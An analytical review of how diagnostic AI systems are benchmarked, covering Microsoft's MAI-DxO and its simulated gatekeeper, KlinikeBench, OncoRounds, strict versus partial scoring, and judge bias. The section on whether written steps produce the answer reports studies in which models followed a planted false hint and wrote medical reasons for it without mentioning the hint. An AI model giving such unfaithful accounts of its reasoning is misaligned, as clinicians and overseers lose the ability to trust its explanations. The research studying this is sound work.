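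### From printed case to encounter

Each encounter begins with a summary of two or three sentences. In one, a 52-year-old man in Argentina has a fever, low blood oxygen, cloudy patches on images of his lungs, and an unusually high proportion of red cells in his blood. The player, either a doctor or an AI system, can then ask questions, order specific tests, or end the encounter by giving a final diagnosis.

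A language model called the gatekeeper answers the requests. It has the whole printed case, including the diagnosis, and instructions to release only what the player asks for, without interpreting it. The player has to name a specific test, because "blood work" is too vague. Players often requested tests that the printed case didn't mention. In early trials the gatekeeper replied that these results were not available, so the player could infer that the patient's real doctors had followed a different line of investigation. Nori and colleagues then had the gatekeeper invent plausible results, without telling the player they were invented.

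A language model turns each test order into a standard US billing code, and the test's price comes from a large American health system's 2023 list. A visit costs $300, however many questions the player asks. Another model, the judge, compares the final diagnosis with the printed one and scores it from 1 to 5. A 4 or 5 counts as correct, on the reasoning that an answer this close would leave the patient's treatment largely unchanged.

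Microsoft's MAI Diagnostic Orchestrator, or MAI-DxO, makes one language model act as a panel of five doctors. One keeps a ranked list of the three most likely diseases, one picks tests that would tell them apart, one argues against the leading diagnosis, one objects to wasteful spending, and one checks the panel's work for consistency. The panel then agrees on the next step. In one case, a patient in hospital for alcohol withdrawal had drunk hand sanitiser. OpenAI's o3 model, working alone, settled on antibiotic poisoning, ordered a brain scan among other tests, and gave a wrong diagnosis at a cost of $3,431. The MAI-DxO panel considered poisons within the patient's reach and asked about hand sanitiser before ordering any tests. The simulated patient admitted to drinking it, and a test for toxic alcohols supported this. The workup cost $795.

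### Accuracy, cost and the physicians

| | Correct | Average cost per case |
|---|---|---|
| **Physicians** | 19.9% | $2,963 |
| **GPT-4o alone** | 49.3% | $2,745 |
| **o3 alone** | 78.6% | $7,850 |
| **MAI-DxO with o3, on a budget** | 79.9% | $2,396 |
| **MAI-DxO with o3, no budget** | 81.9% | $4,735 |
| **Several MAI-DxO panels combined** | 85.5% | $7,184 |

With o3, the panel mostly reduced costs. The saving was statistically significant, but the rise in accuracy from 78.6 to 81.9 percent, about ten cases, was not. Weaker models gained more accuracy from the panel.

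The physicians were 21 generalists from the US and UK, 17 of them in primary care, with a median of 12 years' experience. They worked through the 56 newest cases using the same gatekeeper, with no limit on time or tests, and spent about 12 minutes on each. The best physician got 41 percent right. MAI-DxO with o3 scored 83.9 percent on the same 56 cases, so the gap isn't explained by the fact that the AI systems were tested on all 304.

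The physicians' working conditions partly explain the result. Nori and colleagues barred them from using search engines, language models and other online sources, because the printed answers are online. Carvalho, Madden and Paramsothy (2025), in *AI vs doctors*, object that real doctors have textbooks and colleagues, and that 21 generalists are too few to support broad conclusions. A family doctor who suspected a rare cancer would refer the patient to a specialist.

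Microsoft has since tested the first objection. A later version of the study appeared in *Science* on 22 October 2026, according to Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor* (2026). The fullest figures are in a Korean news report, *의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개* (박, 2026). MAI-DxO got 83 percent of the conference cases right, physicians without references got 22 percent, and physicians with textbooks and internet search got 36 percent. References therefore seem to add about 14 points, which leaves physicians 47 points behind MAI-DxO. The comparison still leaves out specialists, an objection 박 credits to the news site TechCrunch.

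On a separate set of patients admitted through US emergency rooms, MAI-DxO scored 80 percent and physicians scored 47 percent. Begeek's *DxO* (2026) reports that the system's gains were limited in emergencies and that its results depend heavily on the underlying model. None of these results come from treating patients. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) notes that the simulation did not establish patient outcomes, though Microsoft has arranged a hospital study at Beth Israel Deaconess.

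*GraphDx* (2026) reports a less favourable outside test of MAI-DxO. On cases adapted from medical exam questions, MAI-DxO made the DeepSeek-V3 model more accurate but raised the average cost of a workup from $1,062 to $2,460. With the smaller Llama 3.3, its performance fell sharply. GraphDx is a rival system, so its developers had little reason to get the best out of MAI-DxO. Still, the savings in Microsoft's study may depend on the model and the cases.

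### Confirmed answers and selected patients

The main strength of the printed diagnosis is that doctors confirmed it independently of the AI, usually with tissue or another definitive test. *Teaching large language models to reason like expert diagnosticians* (Buckley, Conci and colleagues, 2025) suggests why this matters. The study tested CaBot, a system that imitates the conference experts, on referral letters for 72 patients whom earlier doctors had failed to diagnose. A US research network eventually diagnosed 26 of these patients, and CaBot named the specific disease or gene for 13 of them (50 percent). For the other 46, the network had only a suggested diagnosis from a review of the records, and CaBot named it for 33 (72 percent). Those patients may have been easier to diagnose, but CaBot may also have made some of the same mistakes as the reviewers, which only further testing would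 reveal.

The journal picks its cases because they are difficult and instructive. The benchmark can measure how often a system finds a rare disease, but not how often it wrongly diagnoses one in ordinary patients, because none of the 304 patients was healthy or had a trivial complaint. Suppose one clinic patient in 1,000 has such a disease, and an AI system finds it 80 percent of the time but also wrongly diagnoses one in 2 percent of everyone else. Among 100,000 patients, it would find 80 of the 100 real cases and raise about 2,000 false alarms, or 25 for each case it found.

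The people who write up a case also know how it ended, and they choose the details accordingly. Even the short opening summaries can include results of earlier investigation, such as the Argentine patient's blood count. Buckley and colleagues removed one kind of help, the normal findings that a doctor had deliberately looked for. The models' first choices were then right only about 2 to 3 percent less often, so including those findings does not seem to help the models much.

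Published cases may also be in a model's training data, so the model could recall the answer. Most of the 56 newest cases came out after the 2025 models' training data ended, and MAI-DxO did about as well on them as on the older ones. Buckley and colleagues also found similar performance on newer cases. This is good evidence that those models were not simply recalling answers, but it doesn't apply to later models. Their training data may include cases that were new in 2025, so each generation of models needs to be tested on newer cases.

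### When the gatekeeper invents a finding

Nori and colleagues printed one complete encounter and marked the invented answers, which made up 12 of the gatekeeper's 21. The patient, a 63-year-old woman, was breathless and swollen, and scans showed thickened tissue around her heart and large blood vessels. She had Erdheim-Chester disease, a rare cancer in which immune cells called histiocytes build up in tissues.

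Some of the gatekeeper's invented results changed the course of the workup. MAI-DxO first suspected IgG4-related disease, an immune disorder that can look much like Erdheim-Chester disease, and ordered the blood test for it. The gatekeeper made up a normal result, and MAI-DxO moved Erdheim-Chester disease to the top of its list. It then ordered a biopsy and X-rays of the legs. The gatekeeper invented the dense bone that is typical of the disease and the microscope findings from the biopsy. Only the biopsy's genetic result came from the printed case.

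The gatekeeper has access to the diagnosis, so the results it invents will tend to fit that diagnosis. A player who orders the right test is likely to get a textbook result, whereas a real patient might have a misleading blood level or bones that look normal. Physicians who reviewed 508 of the gatekeeper's replies flagged only eight, and concluded that none revealed the diagnosis. But they were looking for replies that revealed more than the request justified, and could not check what the patient's own test would have shown. *SDBench*, the benchmark's project page by Nori, Daswani and colleagues, still lists invented results as part of the design.

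The alternative is to reply that no result exists, as Wu and colleagues do in their chest-pain exercise. *Safe to Stop?* (2026) does the same for 1,834 emergency patients with abdominal pain. This keeps invented results out of the record, but it brings back the clue that Microsoft wanted to remove. *Safe to Stop?* therefore describes its benchmark as a replay of logged cases, not a simulation of what would have followed from other tests.

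### How specific the answer has to be

The woman's biopsy showed a mutation called BRAF V600E. The printed diagnosis was "Erdheim-Chester disease", and MAI-DxO gave the same name. If the journal had printed "Erdheim-Chester disease with a BRAF V600E mutation" instead, MAI-DxO's answer would have been correct under a rule that accepts the broad name of the disease, but wrong under a rule that requires the subtype.

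A rule based on treatment would also count it as wrong, because doctors use the mutation to decide whether to prescribe drugs that block the mutated protein. That seems right if the score is meant to measure whether a patient would get appropriate treatment, as Microsoft's is. If the question is only whether the AI recognised the disease, the broad name should be enough.

The choice of matching rule can reverse which of two AI systems scores higher. For example, two imaginary systems could diagnose the same 100 cancer cases, each with a printed answer that includes a mutation.

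| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| **Names the disease and the mutation** | 40 | 60 |
| **Names only the disease; treatment would be the same** | 15 | 5 |
| **Names only the disease; treatment would differ** | 25 | 5 |
| **Names the wrong disease** | 20 | 30 |
| **Error rate if the broad name counts** | 20% | 30% |
| **Error rate if treatment decides** | 45% | 35% |
| **Error rate if the subtype is required** | 60% | 40% |

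System A is better at recognising diseases, but B makes fewer errors under either of the stricter rules. The choice of rule can also change a real system's error rate considerably. For the 72 referral letters, CaBot's error rate was 31 percent if the right broad category was enough, 36 percent if it had to name the specific disease or gene, and 51 percent if the right diagnosis had to be its first choice.

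Deciding whether treatment would differ takes medical judgement. Nori and colleagues suggest that "bacterial endocarditis", an infection of the heart's lining, and the same infection "due to Staphylococcus aureus" would be treated identically, which is doubtful because doctors choose antibiotics to suit the bacterium. Wu and colleagues warn of the opposite mistake, where two diagnoses sound nearly alike but need different treatment. Damage to the wall of the aorta calls for surgery if it is close to the heart, but usually for drugs if it is further down.

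An answer can also omit something the player had already found. MAI-DxO ordered the BRAF test and received the positive result before it named the disease. Under the subtype rule, its answer would be a label failure, even though the process had found the mutation and the result would be in the patient's chart. An evaluator who wants the subtype should ask for it in the instructions or check the transcript before counting an error.

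### Whether model judges agree with physicians

Microsoft's in-house physicians regraded 112 answers, half from MAI-DxO and half from human players, and disagreed with the judge about five. In four of those, they thought the judge had been too strict. The kappa was 0.70 for MAI-DxO's answers and 0.87 for the humans'. These figures are unstable because the samples are small, and when most answers are correct, as MAI-DxO's were, even one or two disagreements lower kappa a lot.

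At a rate of five disputes per 112 answers, 304 answers would produce about 14. That many mistakes can't explain the gap between MAI-DxO and the physicians. They could affect the ten-case difference between o3 alone and MAI-DxO without a budget, but most of that difference would remain if the judge were equally strict with both.

The judge was itself o3, so it might have favoured answers like its own. *GPAgentBench-2K* (2026), a test of AI agents on clinical tasks, includes a check for this bias, since GPT-5.4 was both the judge and one of the models tested. When Claude Opus 4.7 regraded the answers, GPT-5.4's diagnostic accuracy fell only from 64.1 to 63.5 percent, and the ranking of the three models in the check stayed the same. Two senior physicians also graded diagnoses, and their agreement with the GPT-5.4 judge averaged a kappa of 0.92.

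How closely an AI judge agrees with a physician can depend on how the evaluators write the grading rules. Wu and colleagues found that their first judge scored answers an average of 0.32 points lower than a physician did, on a scale of 1 to 5. After they revised the rules and changed the judge model, the average difference shrank to 0.03. But they adjusted the rules to match one physician's scores on the same answers, so the improvement may be smaller on new ones. An average difference close to zero can also result from generous and harsh mistakes that cancel out.

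### Cost as a measure of the workup

Nori and colleagues use a test's price to stand in for other things that should make a doctor hesitate to order it, such as its invasiveness and the wait for a result. Pricing tests discourages one kind of bad process, ordering scans and biopsies indiscriminately, but it can't reveal a missing test, because leaving out a test always makes the workup cheaper. A player who guessed Erdheim-Chester disease from the opening summary and ordered nothing would get full marks at almost no cost. The diagnosis would be a lucky guess, and no doctor could responsibly start cancer treatment without a biopsy.

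In the chest-pain exercise, the cheapest model was not the safest. Qwen3.8-27B had the highest score and the lowest median cost, at $105 per patient, but it missed 42 of the 139 emergencies. A related model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, cost $374 and scored slightly lower on average, but missed only 34. Eight patients is a small difference. Some of the models' misses, however, had a clear cause in the workup. Once a heart attack seemed unlikely, the models never ordered the CT scan that would have shown a torn aorta or a clot in the lung.

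Spending more doesn't guarantee a better process either. Four Chinese emergency physicians attempted the same cases in translation. They spent $613 per patient, more than any of the models, and missed a third of the emergencies. Wu and colleagues attribute the expense partly to defensive medicine, ordering extra tests for fear of blame.

A more direct method is to write down beforehand what each workup must include. *KlinikeBench* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2026) did this for 333 simulated patients. Clinicians wrote each case and a hidden list of the questions the AI must ask and the actions it must take, such as ordering a test or making a referral. Claude Opus 5 gave the right diagnosis in 90.7 percent of cases but took every required action in only 44.1 percent. It met all requirements, including the questions, in 29.4 percent.

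These figures make the workups look worse than they were, because a single omission fails the whole case. The typical case required five actions. A model that takes each action with an independent probability of 85 percent would complete all five in only 44 percent of cases (0.85⁵). Other clinicians might also consider some of the missing actions optional. GPT-5.3-codex's omissions are harder to excuse. It diagnosed 84.4 percent of the patients correctly but completed all the required actions in only 8.7 percent of cases. By the same calculation, it skipped nearly two in every five required actions.

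## Staged cases: correct final diagnoses reached by weak workups

In KlinikeBench, models often gave the right diagnosis after skipping steps that clinicians thought essential. Researchers can look for the same pattern by revealing a case in stages and asking for an answer at each one. *Large Language Model Performance and Clinical Reasoning Tasks* (Rao, Esmail and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 language models this way on 29 standard teaching cases. The models were good at naming the final diagnosis once they had the test results, but much worse at listing possible diagnoses beforehand.

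*AI Remains Lacking in Clinical Reasoning Abilities*, a press release about the study from the hospital group Mass General Brigham, reports that all the models reached a correct final diagnosis more than 90 percent of the time when they had all the relevant information, but failed to produce an appropriate differential diagnosis more than 80 percent of the time. The two figures seem to come from different scoring rules, which makes the contrast look larger than it is.

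### What counted as a failed differential

The cases come from the MSD Manual, a medical reference work with interactive cases on its website. Each case has select-all-that-apply questions about which conditions belong on the differential diagnosis, which tests to order, what the final diagnosis is, and how to treat it. The models answered in free text and worked through every case three times. Medical students, one per answer, matched the answers to the manual's options and scored them against its key.

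An answer received full credit only if it included every correct option and no incorrect one, and Rao and colleagues counted anything less as a failure. If the key has six conditions, a model fails by listing five of them, and it also fails by listing all six and adding one that the key rejects. By this rule, according to HealthDay's *Large Language Models Perform Poorly for Differential Diagnosis* (2026), every model failed more than 80 percent of the differential questions, while failure rates for the final diagnosis stayed below 40 percent. (The paper's own text has "often exceeding 0.80".)

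The gap is smaller with partial credit. The health newsletter Peter Attia MD puts accuracy at around 75 percent for the differential and 85 to 95 percent for final diagnosis and management. A regression by Rao and colleagues puts the gap at 21 points, compared with more than 40 under the all-or-nothing rule. The press release's 90 percent accuracy for final diagnoses fits the partial-credit scores, but its 80 percent failure rate for differentials is an all-or-nothing figure.

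The stricter rule widens the gap because, as in KlinikeBench, one misjudged option fails the whole answer. A model that judges each option correctly with an independent probability of 75 percent will fail a differential question with six options 82 percent of the time (1 − 0.75⁶). With 90 percent accuracy per option, it will fail a final-diagnosis question with four options 34 percent of the time (1 − 0.9⁴). The numbers of options are invented, but the examples show that moderate differences in accuracy can produce failure rates like the published ones.

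The remaining 20 points or so are probably a real weakness, but it is less clear what kind. Rao and colleagues conclude that the models settle on a single answer too early, but the failure rate can't establish that because it counts lists that are too long the same as lists that are too short. Better evidence comes from the script concordance test, in which the test-taker is given a possible diagnosis and a new finding and judges how much the finding should change the diagnosis's likelihood. The answer is then compared with those of an expert panel. Jiang and colleagues describe a study that put 750 such questions to ten models. The models chose the most extreme changes too often and rarely answered that a finding made no difference.

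No physicians answered the MSD questions, and physicians might also fail most of the differentials under an all-or-nothing rule. Rao and colleagues say they did not design the study to compare models with clinicians. They also left optional reasoning settings off, and some of the models, such as Gemini 1.5 Flash, were already old. Some of the same researchers had found the same pattern in *Assessing the Utility of ChatGPT Throughout the Entire Clinical Workflow* (2023), which tested ChatGPT on 36 of the manual's cases. ChatGPT scored highest on the final diagnosis, at 76.9 percent, and lowest on the initial differential.

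Rao and colleagues measured how complete the list of possible diagnoses was. Wang, Yang and Guo (2026) used a more lenient rule, measuring how early the right diagnosis appeared, and got a different picture. In *Stepwise Diagnostic Evaluation of Chinese Large Language Models*, they asked four Chinese models for three possible diagnoses after the medical history and for a final one after the examination and test results, then checked whether the reference diagnosis was among the three and how high the model had ranked it. For chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, a common lung disease, the models were right 82 to 93 percent of the time at every stage, with hardly any gap between stages. For relapsing polychondritis, a rare cartilage disease, one model rose from 36 to 79 percent as the results came in. But a list that includes the right disease gets full marks under this rule even if it leaves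 out a more dangerous one that the doctor ought to exclude.

Rao and colleagues also report a combined score, PrIME-LLM, which they designed to reward balanced performance. They plot a model's accuracy in five areas on a five-pointed chart, join the points, and divide the area inside by the area for a perfect model. If the accuracies are *a*₁ to *a*₅ in order around the chart, then

score = (*a*₁*a*₂ + *a*₂*a*₃ + *a*₃*a*₄ + *a*₄*a*₅ + *a*₅*a*₁) / 5

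A model with 82 percent accuracy in every area scores 0.82², or 0.672. A model with 90 percent in four areas and 50 percent in the fifth has the same average and scores 0.666, so one serious weakness lowers the score by only 0.006. The models' scores range from 0.64 to 0.78, lower and further apart than their overall accuracies of 0.81 to 0.90, mainly because the formula roughly squares the accuracy. The two measures rank the models almost identically (a rank correlation of 0.98), so the differential scores themselves are a better guide to the weak differentials.

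The models reached their correct final diagnoses from a workup that somebody else had planned, which also limits what those diagnoses show. According to the press release, the models received the next stage's information even if they had failed the differential. A doctor who leaves a disease off the list may never order the test that would reveal it, but these models got the result anyway.

### Blood cancer cases in which the model has to ask

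A model's omissions can affect its diagnosis only if it has to request the information. *Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning* (Braitsch, Schmalbrock and colleagues, 2026) describes a test with this requirement, OncoRounds, which covers cancers of the blood. A haematologist wrote 20 difficult cases from scratch so that they would not be in any model's training data, and other specialists reviewed them. Each case has three rounds: a first outpatient visit, a hospital workup with scans and biopsies, and a final round in which genetic results and the full treatment history become available. In each round, the model requests one item at a time until it decides to give a diagnosis, a differential diagnosis and a treatment plan.

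Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest of the 32 models, with 68.1 percent overall. On average, the models scored 66.6 percent for the diagnosis, 58.8 percent for treatment and 43.6 percent for the differential, which was every model's weakest part. The scoring here gives half marks for partly correct answers and does not require a complete list, so Rao and colleagues' strict rule doesn't fully explain the weakness they found. Braitsch and colleagues caution that the differential is also the most subjective part to score.

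The models obtained about 57 percent of the available information in each of the first two rounds, but only 26 percent in the third. By then they were making fewer than two requests on average before answering, and they often left the genetic tests unread, though these can determine which treatment is right. Models that obtained more of the information also scored higher overall. The correlation was 0.69, so differences in information use statistically account for about half of the variation in scores (0.69² ≈ 0.48).

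Braitsch and colleagues conclude that the main limitation is a failure to seek information rather than a lack of medical knowledge. The correlation doesn't settle this, because a lack of knowledge could produce the same low number of requests. A model that lacks information about which mutation determines the treatment has no basis for requesting the test. Giving the models the results they had failed to request, and measuring how far their scores rose, could separate the two explanations.

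The measure also rewards a model for requesting everything, whereas Microsoft's cost score has the opposite fault. Only a checklist like KlinikeBench's would show whether the model chose the right tests.

Braitsch and colleagues also found that the first diagnosis was wrong or only partly correct in 323 of 630 runs through a case, and that in 212 of these (65.6 percent) the final diagnosis was still not fully correct. They call this anchoring, the tendency to stick with a first impression. But of the 307 runs that began with a correct diagnosis, 156 (50.8 percent) also ended without one.

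| | Fully correct at the end | Not fully correct at the end | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Correct at first** | 151 | 156 | 307 |
| **Wrong or partly correct at first** | 111 | 212 | 323 |
| **All runs** | 262 | 368 | 630 |

Across all the runs, 58.4 percent of final diagnoses were not fully correct. In runs that began with an incorrect diagnosis, the figure was 65.6 percent, only seven points higher, and some of that difference must come from cases that were hard throughout. Incorrect diagnoses persisted only a third more often than correct ones survived (65.6 versus 49.2 percent), not at nearly twice the rate, as Braitsch and colleagues write.

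Many models ended badly mainly because the standard became stricter. In the third round, a model had to name the genetic subtype and risk group, and "acute myeloid leukaemia" alone earned only half marks. In one case, 26 of the 29 models that were right at first lost full marks for this reason, even though many had correctly updated the diagnosis as the disease progressed. Across all cases, completely wrong diagnoses fell from 17.0 to 11.6 percent between the first and third rounds. So the models were usually in the right area but not specific enough, as one would expect if they had not looked at the genetic results, and a process failure plausibly caused the label failure.

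### Three meanings of "process"

A doctor's diagnostic process includes what the doctor does and what the doctor thinks, and a reviewer usually takes the reasoning written in the chart as a fair account of the thinking. With a language model, it is better to separate the actions it takes, the reasoning it writes, and the computation that produces both.

Actions are the easiest to check. In *ClinDEF* (Tang, Yu and colleagues, 2025), a model talks to a simulated patient and can only ask a question, order a test, or give a diagnosis. The transcript records every move, so an evaluator can count how many turns the model needed and how many relevant findings it uncovered. Fifteen models each diagnosed between 48 and 73 percent of the patients correctly. A model judge also rated the quality of each consultation in seven respects, including the thoroughness of the history and the justification for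 each test. One of the seven is whether the diagnosis was correct, so the quality score partly measures accuracy again. A separate process score would have to leave that item out.

A reasoning trace is the text in which a model sets out steps towards its answer. Researchers have scored these traces with rubrics borrowed from medical education. OncoRounds adapts R-IDEA, a revision of IDEA, which medical educators developed to assess doctors' admission notes. The rubric gives up to four points for summarising the case, and up to two each for the differential diagnosis, the explanation linking findings to diseases, and the consideration of alternatives. OncoRounds counted six or more of the ten points as high-quality reasoning.

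Jiang and colleagues, who reviewed such rubrics in October 2026, explain that R-IDEA measures how well someone has written down their reasoning. The revision raised agreement between human raters to 0.84, where 1 is perfect, from between 0.53 and 0.64 depending on the part of the form. Nobody has yet established that it is as reliable for language model output.

Braitsch and colleagues scored 1,008 traces from the 17 models that reveal their full reasoning, and 91 percent reached the threshold. Yet in the first and third rounds, the 32 models together gave fully correct diagnoses less than half the time. If the 17 models did about as well as the rest, at least four in ten of the traces must have reached the threshold despite a wrong or incomplete diagnosis.

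According to the paper's abstract, the reasoning scores "decorrelated from accuracy", but in the results the two had a positive correlation of 0.56 across the models (*p* = 0.02). The results are more reliable than the abstract here. Models with better reasoning traces tended to answer more accurately, though there were exceptions, such as GPT-OSS 120B, which averaged 8.90 out of 10 for its reasoning and only 56.4 percent for its answers. The abstract may mean that the reasoning scores were high in absolute terms while accuracy was not. Because the correlation compares averages for whole models, it doesn't show whether a given model's better-argued answers were more often right, which is what a doctor reading one answer would want to know.

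Another weakness of the reasoning scores is that the judge, Claude Opus 4.6, was also one of the models being tested, and it came first overall. Two of the three highest reasoning scores went to other Claude models. Those models may have reasoned well, but their scores may also reflect a bias toward a style similar to the judge's own. One of the researchers checked a random sample of 50 scores. GPT-5 Mini, which was also being tested, graded the answers, but its grades agreed well with the haematologist's (a weighted kappa of 0.80).

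Claude Opus 4.6 also checked the traces for reasoning errors and found them in only 8.8 percent. It judged each trace by the information the tested model had at the time, which protects against hindsight bias. But Braitsch and colleagues did not count incomplete workups or missed findings as reasoning errors, because other parts of the benchmark covered them. A trace could have no recorded error even if the model never requested the decisive test. For most models, reasoning scores even rose slightly in the third round, when the traces were longer and the models requested least. Written reasoning can look good when the model's actions are poor, so evaluators should score the two separately.

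### Whether the written steps produce the answer

The third kind of process is the computation inside the model, a very large number of arithmetic operations that nobody can read as an argument. The trace is one of its outputs. Faithfulness is the degree to which the trace reflects what produced the answer. Suppose a patient's description closely resembles a published case, and the model recognises it, gives the published diagnosis, and then writes a textbook argument from the symptoms. The diagnosis may be correct and the argument medically sound, but the argument did not produce the diagnosis. The model may fail on the next patient, who has the same disease but an unfamiliar description.

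Doctors also justify decisions after the fact, and Jiang and colleagues note that the assumption behind IDEA was doubtful even for human authors. But with a model, researchers can test the assumption by changing the trace or the question and running the model again. Reading the trace more carefully cannot replace this test, because a reader applying a rubric can check only what the text contains.

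In *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026), Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues ran the first such test in medicine that Jiang and colleagues could find. They gave ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro 100 multiple-choice questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam and asked for step-by-step reasoning. They then removed one step at a time and had the model answer again. Only about one removal in ten changed the answer.

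Afolabi and colleagues add that removing steps improved answers more often than it harmed them, which would be strange if the steps were useful. This is true only of the rates, because they calculated improvement among the questions a model had first got wrong and harm among the far more numerous questions it had got right. ChatGPT began with 92 right answers and 8 wrong ones. Judging by its published scores, a removal spoiled roughly 5 percent of the right answers, or between four and five, and corrected about a third of the wrong ones, or between two and three. Its average accuracy therefore fell by two points, and the other two models' accuracy also fell slightly. Most single steps still made no difference, but as Jiang and colleagues point out, this may also happen because the remaining text repeats a step's content.

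A second experiment by Afolabi and colleagues is harder to dismiss. They added a false hint to each question, such as a line stating that the correct answer was B. The models followed the hint between 74 and 85 percent of the time, although they had answered about nine in ten questions correctly without hints. Claude mentioned the hint in about half of these cases, and ChatGPT and Gemini almost never did. Their traces contained medical reasons for answers they had adopted because of the hint. The models' choices hardly changed, however, when the worked examples in the prompt always had B as the right answer.

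In *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning*, Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026) tested 14 models on edited questions. In one question about preventing acute mountain sickness, they replaced "acute" with "chronic", but Llama-3.1-8B still wrote about acute mountain sickness and gave the same answer. Of the edits to severity, negation, and the patient's age or sex, 72.9 percent changed neither the answer nor the relevant wording in the reasoning trace.

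That figure probably overstates the problem. Two clinicians reviewed 197 edited questions and thought the original answer was still defensible in 98.5 percent of them, so the models were usually right not to change it. A doctor, too, might not mention a new age that made no difference. Two other results from Xu and colleagues are better evidence. Accuracy did not fall when they corrupted the written steps or when they stopped asking for steps. Most of the models were small, and all the questions came from multiple-choice tests. If a model can answer such a question at once, it doesn't need the written steps. They may matter more in a long case with several rounds of results.

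Patel (2026), in *Clinical Reasoning Graphs*, tested whether a model reasons in a similar way about similar patients. Expert doctors are thought to have a reusable pattern for, say, kidney disease with protein in the urine, which they adapt to each patient. Patel collected 750 reasoning traces from five models on 50 of the *New England Journal*'s case conferences. GPT-5.4 converted each trace into a diagram linking findings to the diagnoses they support or count against, and a formula scored the similarity between diagrams from 0 to 1. Diagrams for clinically similar cases were about as alike as those for dissimilar ones (0.475 against 0.472). Two models' diagrams of the same case had an average similarity of 0.488 when both diagnosed it correctly and 0.484 when both were wrong.

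By this measure, consistency of reasoning wasn't associated with correctness. But the measure is weak and could easily have missed a real difference in medical content. Diagrams with randomly shuffled labels still had a similarity of 0.466, because about nine-tenths of the score comes from the general form of the diagrams, and shared findings and diagnoses contribute almost nothing. Patel acknowledges that the result is evidence against detectable patterns, not proof that none exist, and that no physicians did the same cases for comparison. Similarity also doesn't measure quality, since two sound workups of one patient can take different routes.

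### Scoring the label and the process together

All these studies report separately how often models were right and how good their work was. An evaluator can't tell from these averages exactly how many correct diagnoses came from poor work, the combination that Newman-Toker calls lucky. Suppose a model diagnoses 100 patients, with 90 correct labels and 60 sound workups. Anywhere from 30 to 40 of the correct labels could have come from unsound workups. The number is at least 30 because only 60 correct labels can have come from sound workups, and at most 40 because only 40 workups were unsound.

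| | All errors follow unsound work | Errors unrelated to the work | All errors follow sound work |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Right label, sound work** | 60 | 54 | 50 |
| **Right label, unsound work** | 30 | 36 | 40 |
| **Wrong label, sound work** | 0 | 6 | 10 |
| **Wrong label, unsound work** | 10 | 4 | 0 |
| **Error rate after sound work** | 0% | 10% | 17% |
| **Error rate after unsound work** | 25% | 10% | 0% |

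The three possibilities would call for different responses. In the first, better workups might prevent every error, and a doctor should distrust any diagnosis that follows a poor workup. In the second, the quality of the workup doesn't predict whether the diagnosis is correct. The third would suggest that the process score is faulty, perhaps because it rewards routine tests that mislead the model.

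On KlinikeBench, Claude Opus 5 gave the correct diagnosis in 90.7 percent of cases and took all the required actions in 44.1 percent, so between 46.6 and 55.9 percent of its cases combined a right label with an incomplete workup. For GPT-5.3-codex the range is 75.7 to 84.4 percent. In general, if a share *L* of cases have the right label and a share *P* have a sound workup, the share with a right label and an unsound workup is at least *L* − *P* (or zero, if that is negative) and at most the smaller of *L* and 1 − *P*.

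To replace a range with a single number, an evaluator has to score both the reasoning and the final diagnosis for each patient and publish the counts. A correlation across models can't replace those counts, because a stronger model may write and diagnose better even if its well-argued answers are no more reliable than its others. The sample also has to include enough wrong diagnoses, since with only ten, a difference between 25 percent and zero depends on very few patients.

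Evaluators must also decide what counts as a sound workup. Averaging over a checklist can hide a dangerous omission. Jiang and colleagues describe a test by Ismail and colleagues in which clinicians weighted each item by its importance. Models met 80 to 90 percent of the simple, low-stakes items but only 32 to 42 percent of the critical ones. An evaluator who required only most of the items would pass some workups that left out an emergency referral. Jiang and colleagues therefore propose capping the score when a safety-critical item is missed, however good the rest is. An all-or-nothing rule is reasonable for a few items of that kind, but when applied to a long list of conditions that differ in importance, as in the MSD cases, it turns small disagreements into failures.

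### Whether a model has to work like a physician

One might object that the process doesn't matter if the labels are reliable. Doctors prescribe some drugs without fully understanding how they work, because trials have shown that they are effective. A model that always gave the right diagnosis would be useful even if it never listed an alternative and its explanations were invented afterwards. It would lose marks on rubrics such as R-IDEA only for not writing like a good junior doctor.

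The objection is a good one against judging a model by its prose, or by how closely its reasoning resembles an expert's. None of the studies here shows that a model with unfaithful traces gives more wrong diagnoses than an otherwise similar model with faithful ones. The objection is weaker against judging actions. A model that diagnoses accurately from a complete file has been shown to be reliable only with complete files, and in OncoRounds the models that had to assemble the file left much of it empty. Actions also affect the patient directly. An unnecessary biopsy can injure someone, and a missing one can delay treatment. Early in a case, the doctor also uses the differential diagnosis itself to decide which tests come next.

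The objection also assumes that somebody has checked the labels. A label can be checked against an answer key or a tissue sample, but many patients have neither, and some diseases are too rare for anyone to have measured a model's accuracy on them. In those cases, the only available evidence may be about the process.

Its value depends on how much more common errors are after incomplete workups, in cases where both label and process can be checked. If they are no more common, an incomplete workup is no reason to doubt an unconfirmed diagnosis. For now, the record of a model's requests looks more useful than its written reasoning. In OncoRounds, accuracy correlated somewhat more strongly with information use than with reasoning quality (0.69 against 0.56, though over different sets of models), and whether a model requested a test can be checked in the transcript. A persuasive trace can also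 do harm. Braitsch and colleagues cite research in which AI-generated explanations made health professionals rely too much on the system, and a doctor who cannot confirm the diagnosis has little else to correct that overreliance.

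## Sepsis alarms: deciding when an output is late

The language models in the tests above gave a diagnosis when asked. A hospital's sepsis model runs in the background all day, so an evaluator has to judge when it gave a warning as well as whether the warning was right. Sepsis is life-threatening organ failure that develops when the body's response to an infection goes wrong. Doctors treat it with antibiotics and fluids. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) cites research that associates each hour's delay in treatment with a 4 percent increase in mortality.

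A sepsis model computes a risk score from the patient's electronic record every 15 or 20 minutes and alerts staff when the score crosses a threshold. The best-known example is the Epic Sepsis Model. More than half of US hospitals use Epic Systems' records software, and hundreds of them have switched the model on. The model's first version adds up weighted items from the record to give a score from 0 to 100. Each hospital sets its own threshold. The University of Michigan chose 6, within Epic's suggested range of 5 to 8.

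### What the first validation found

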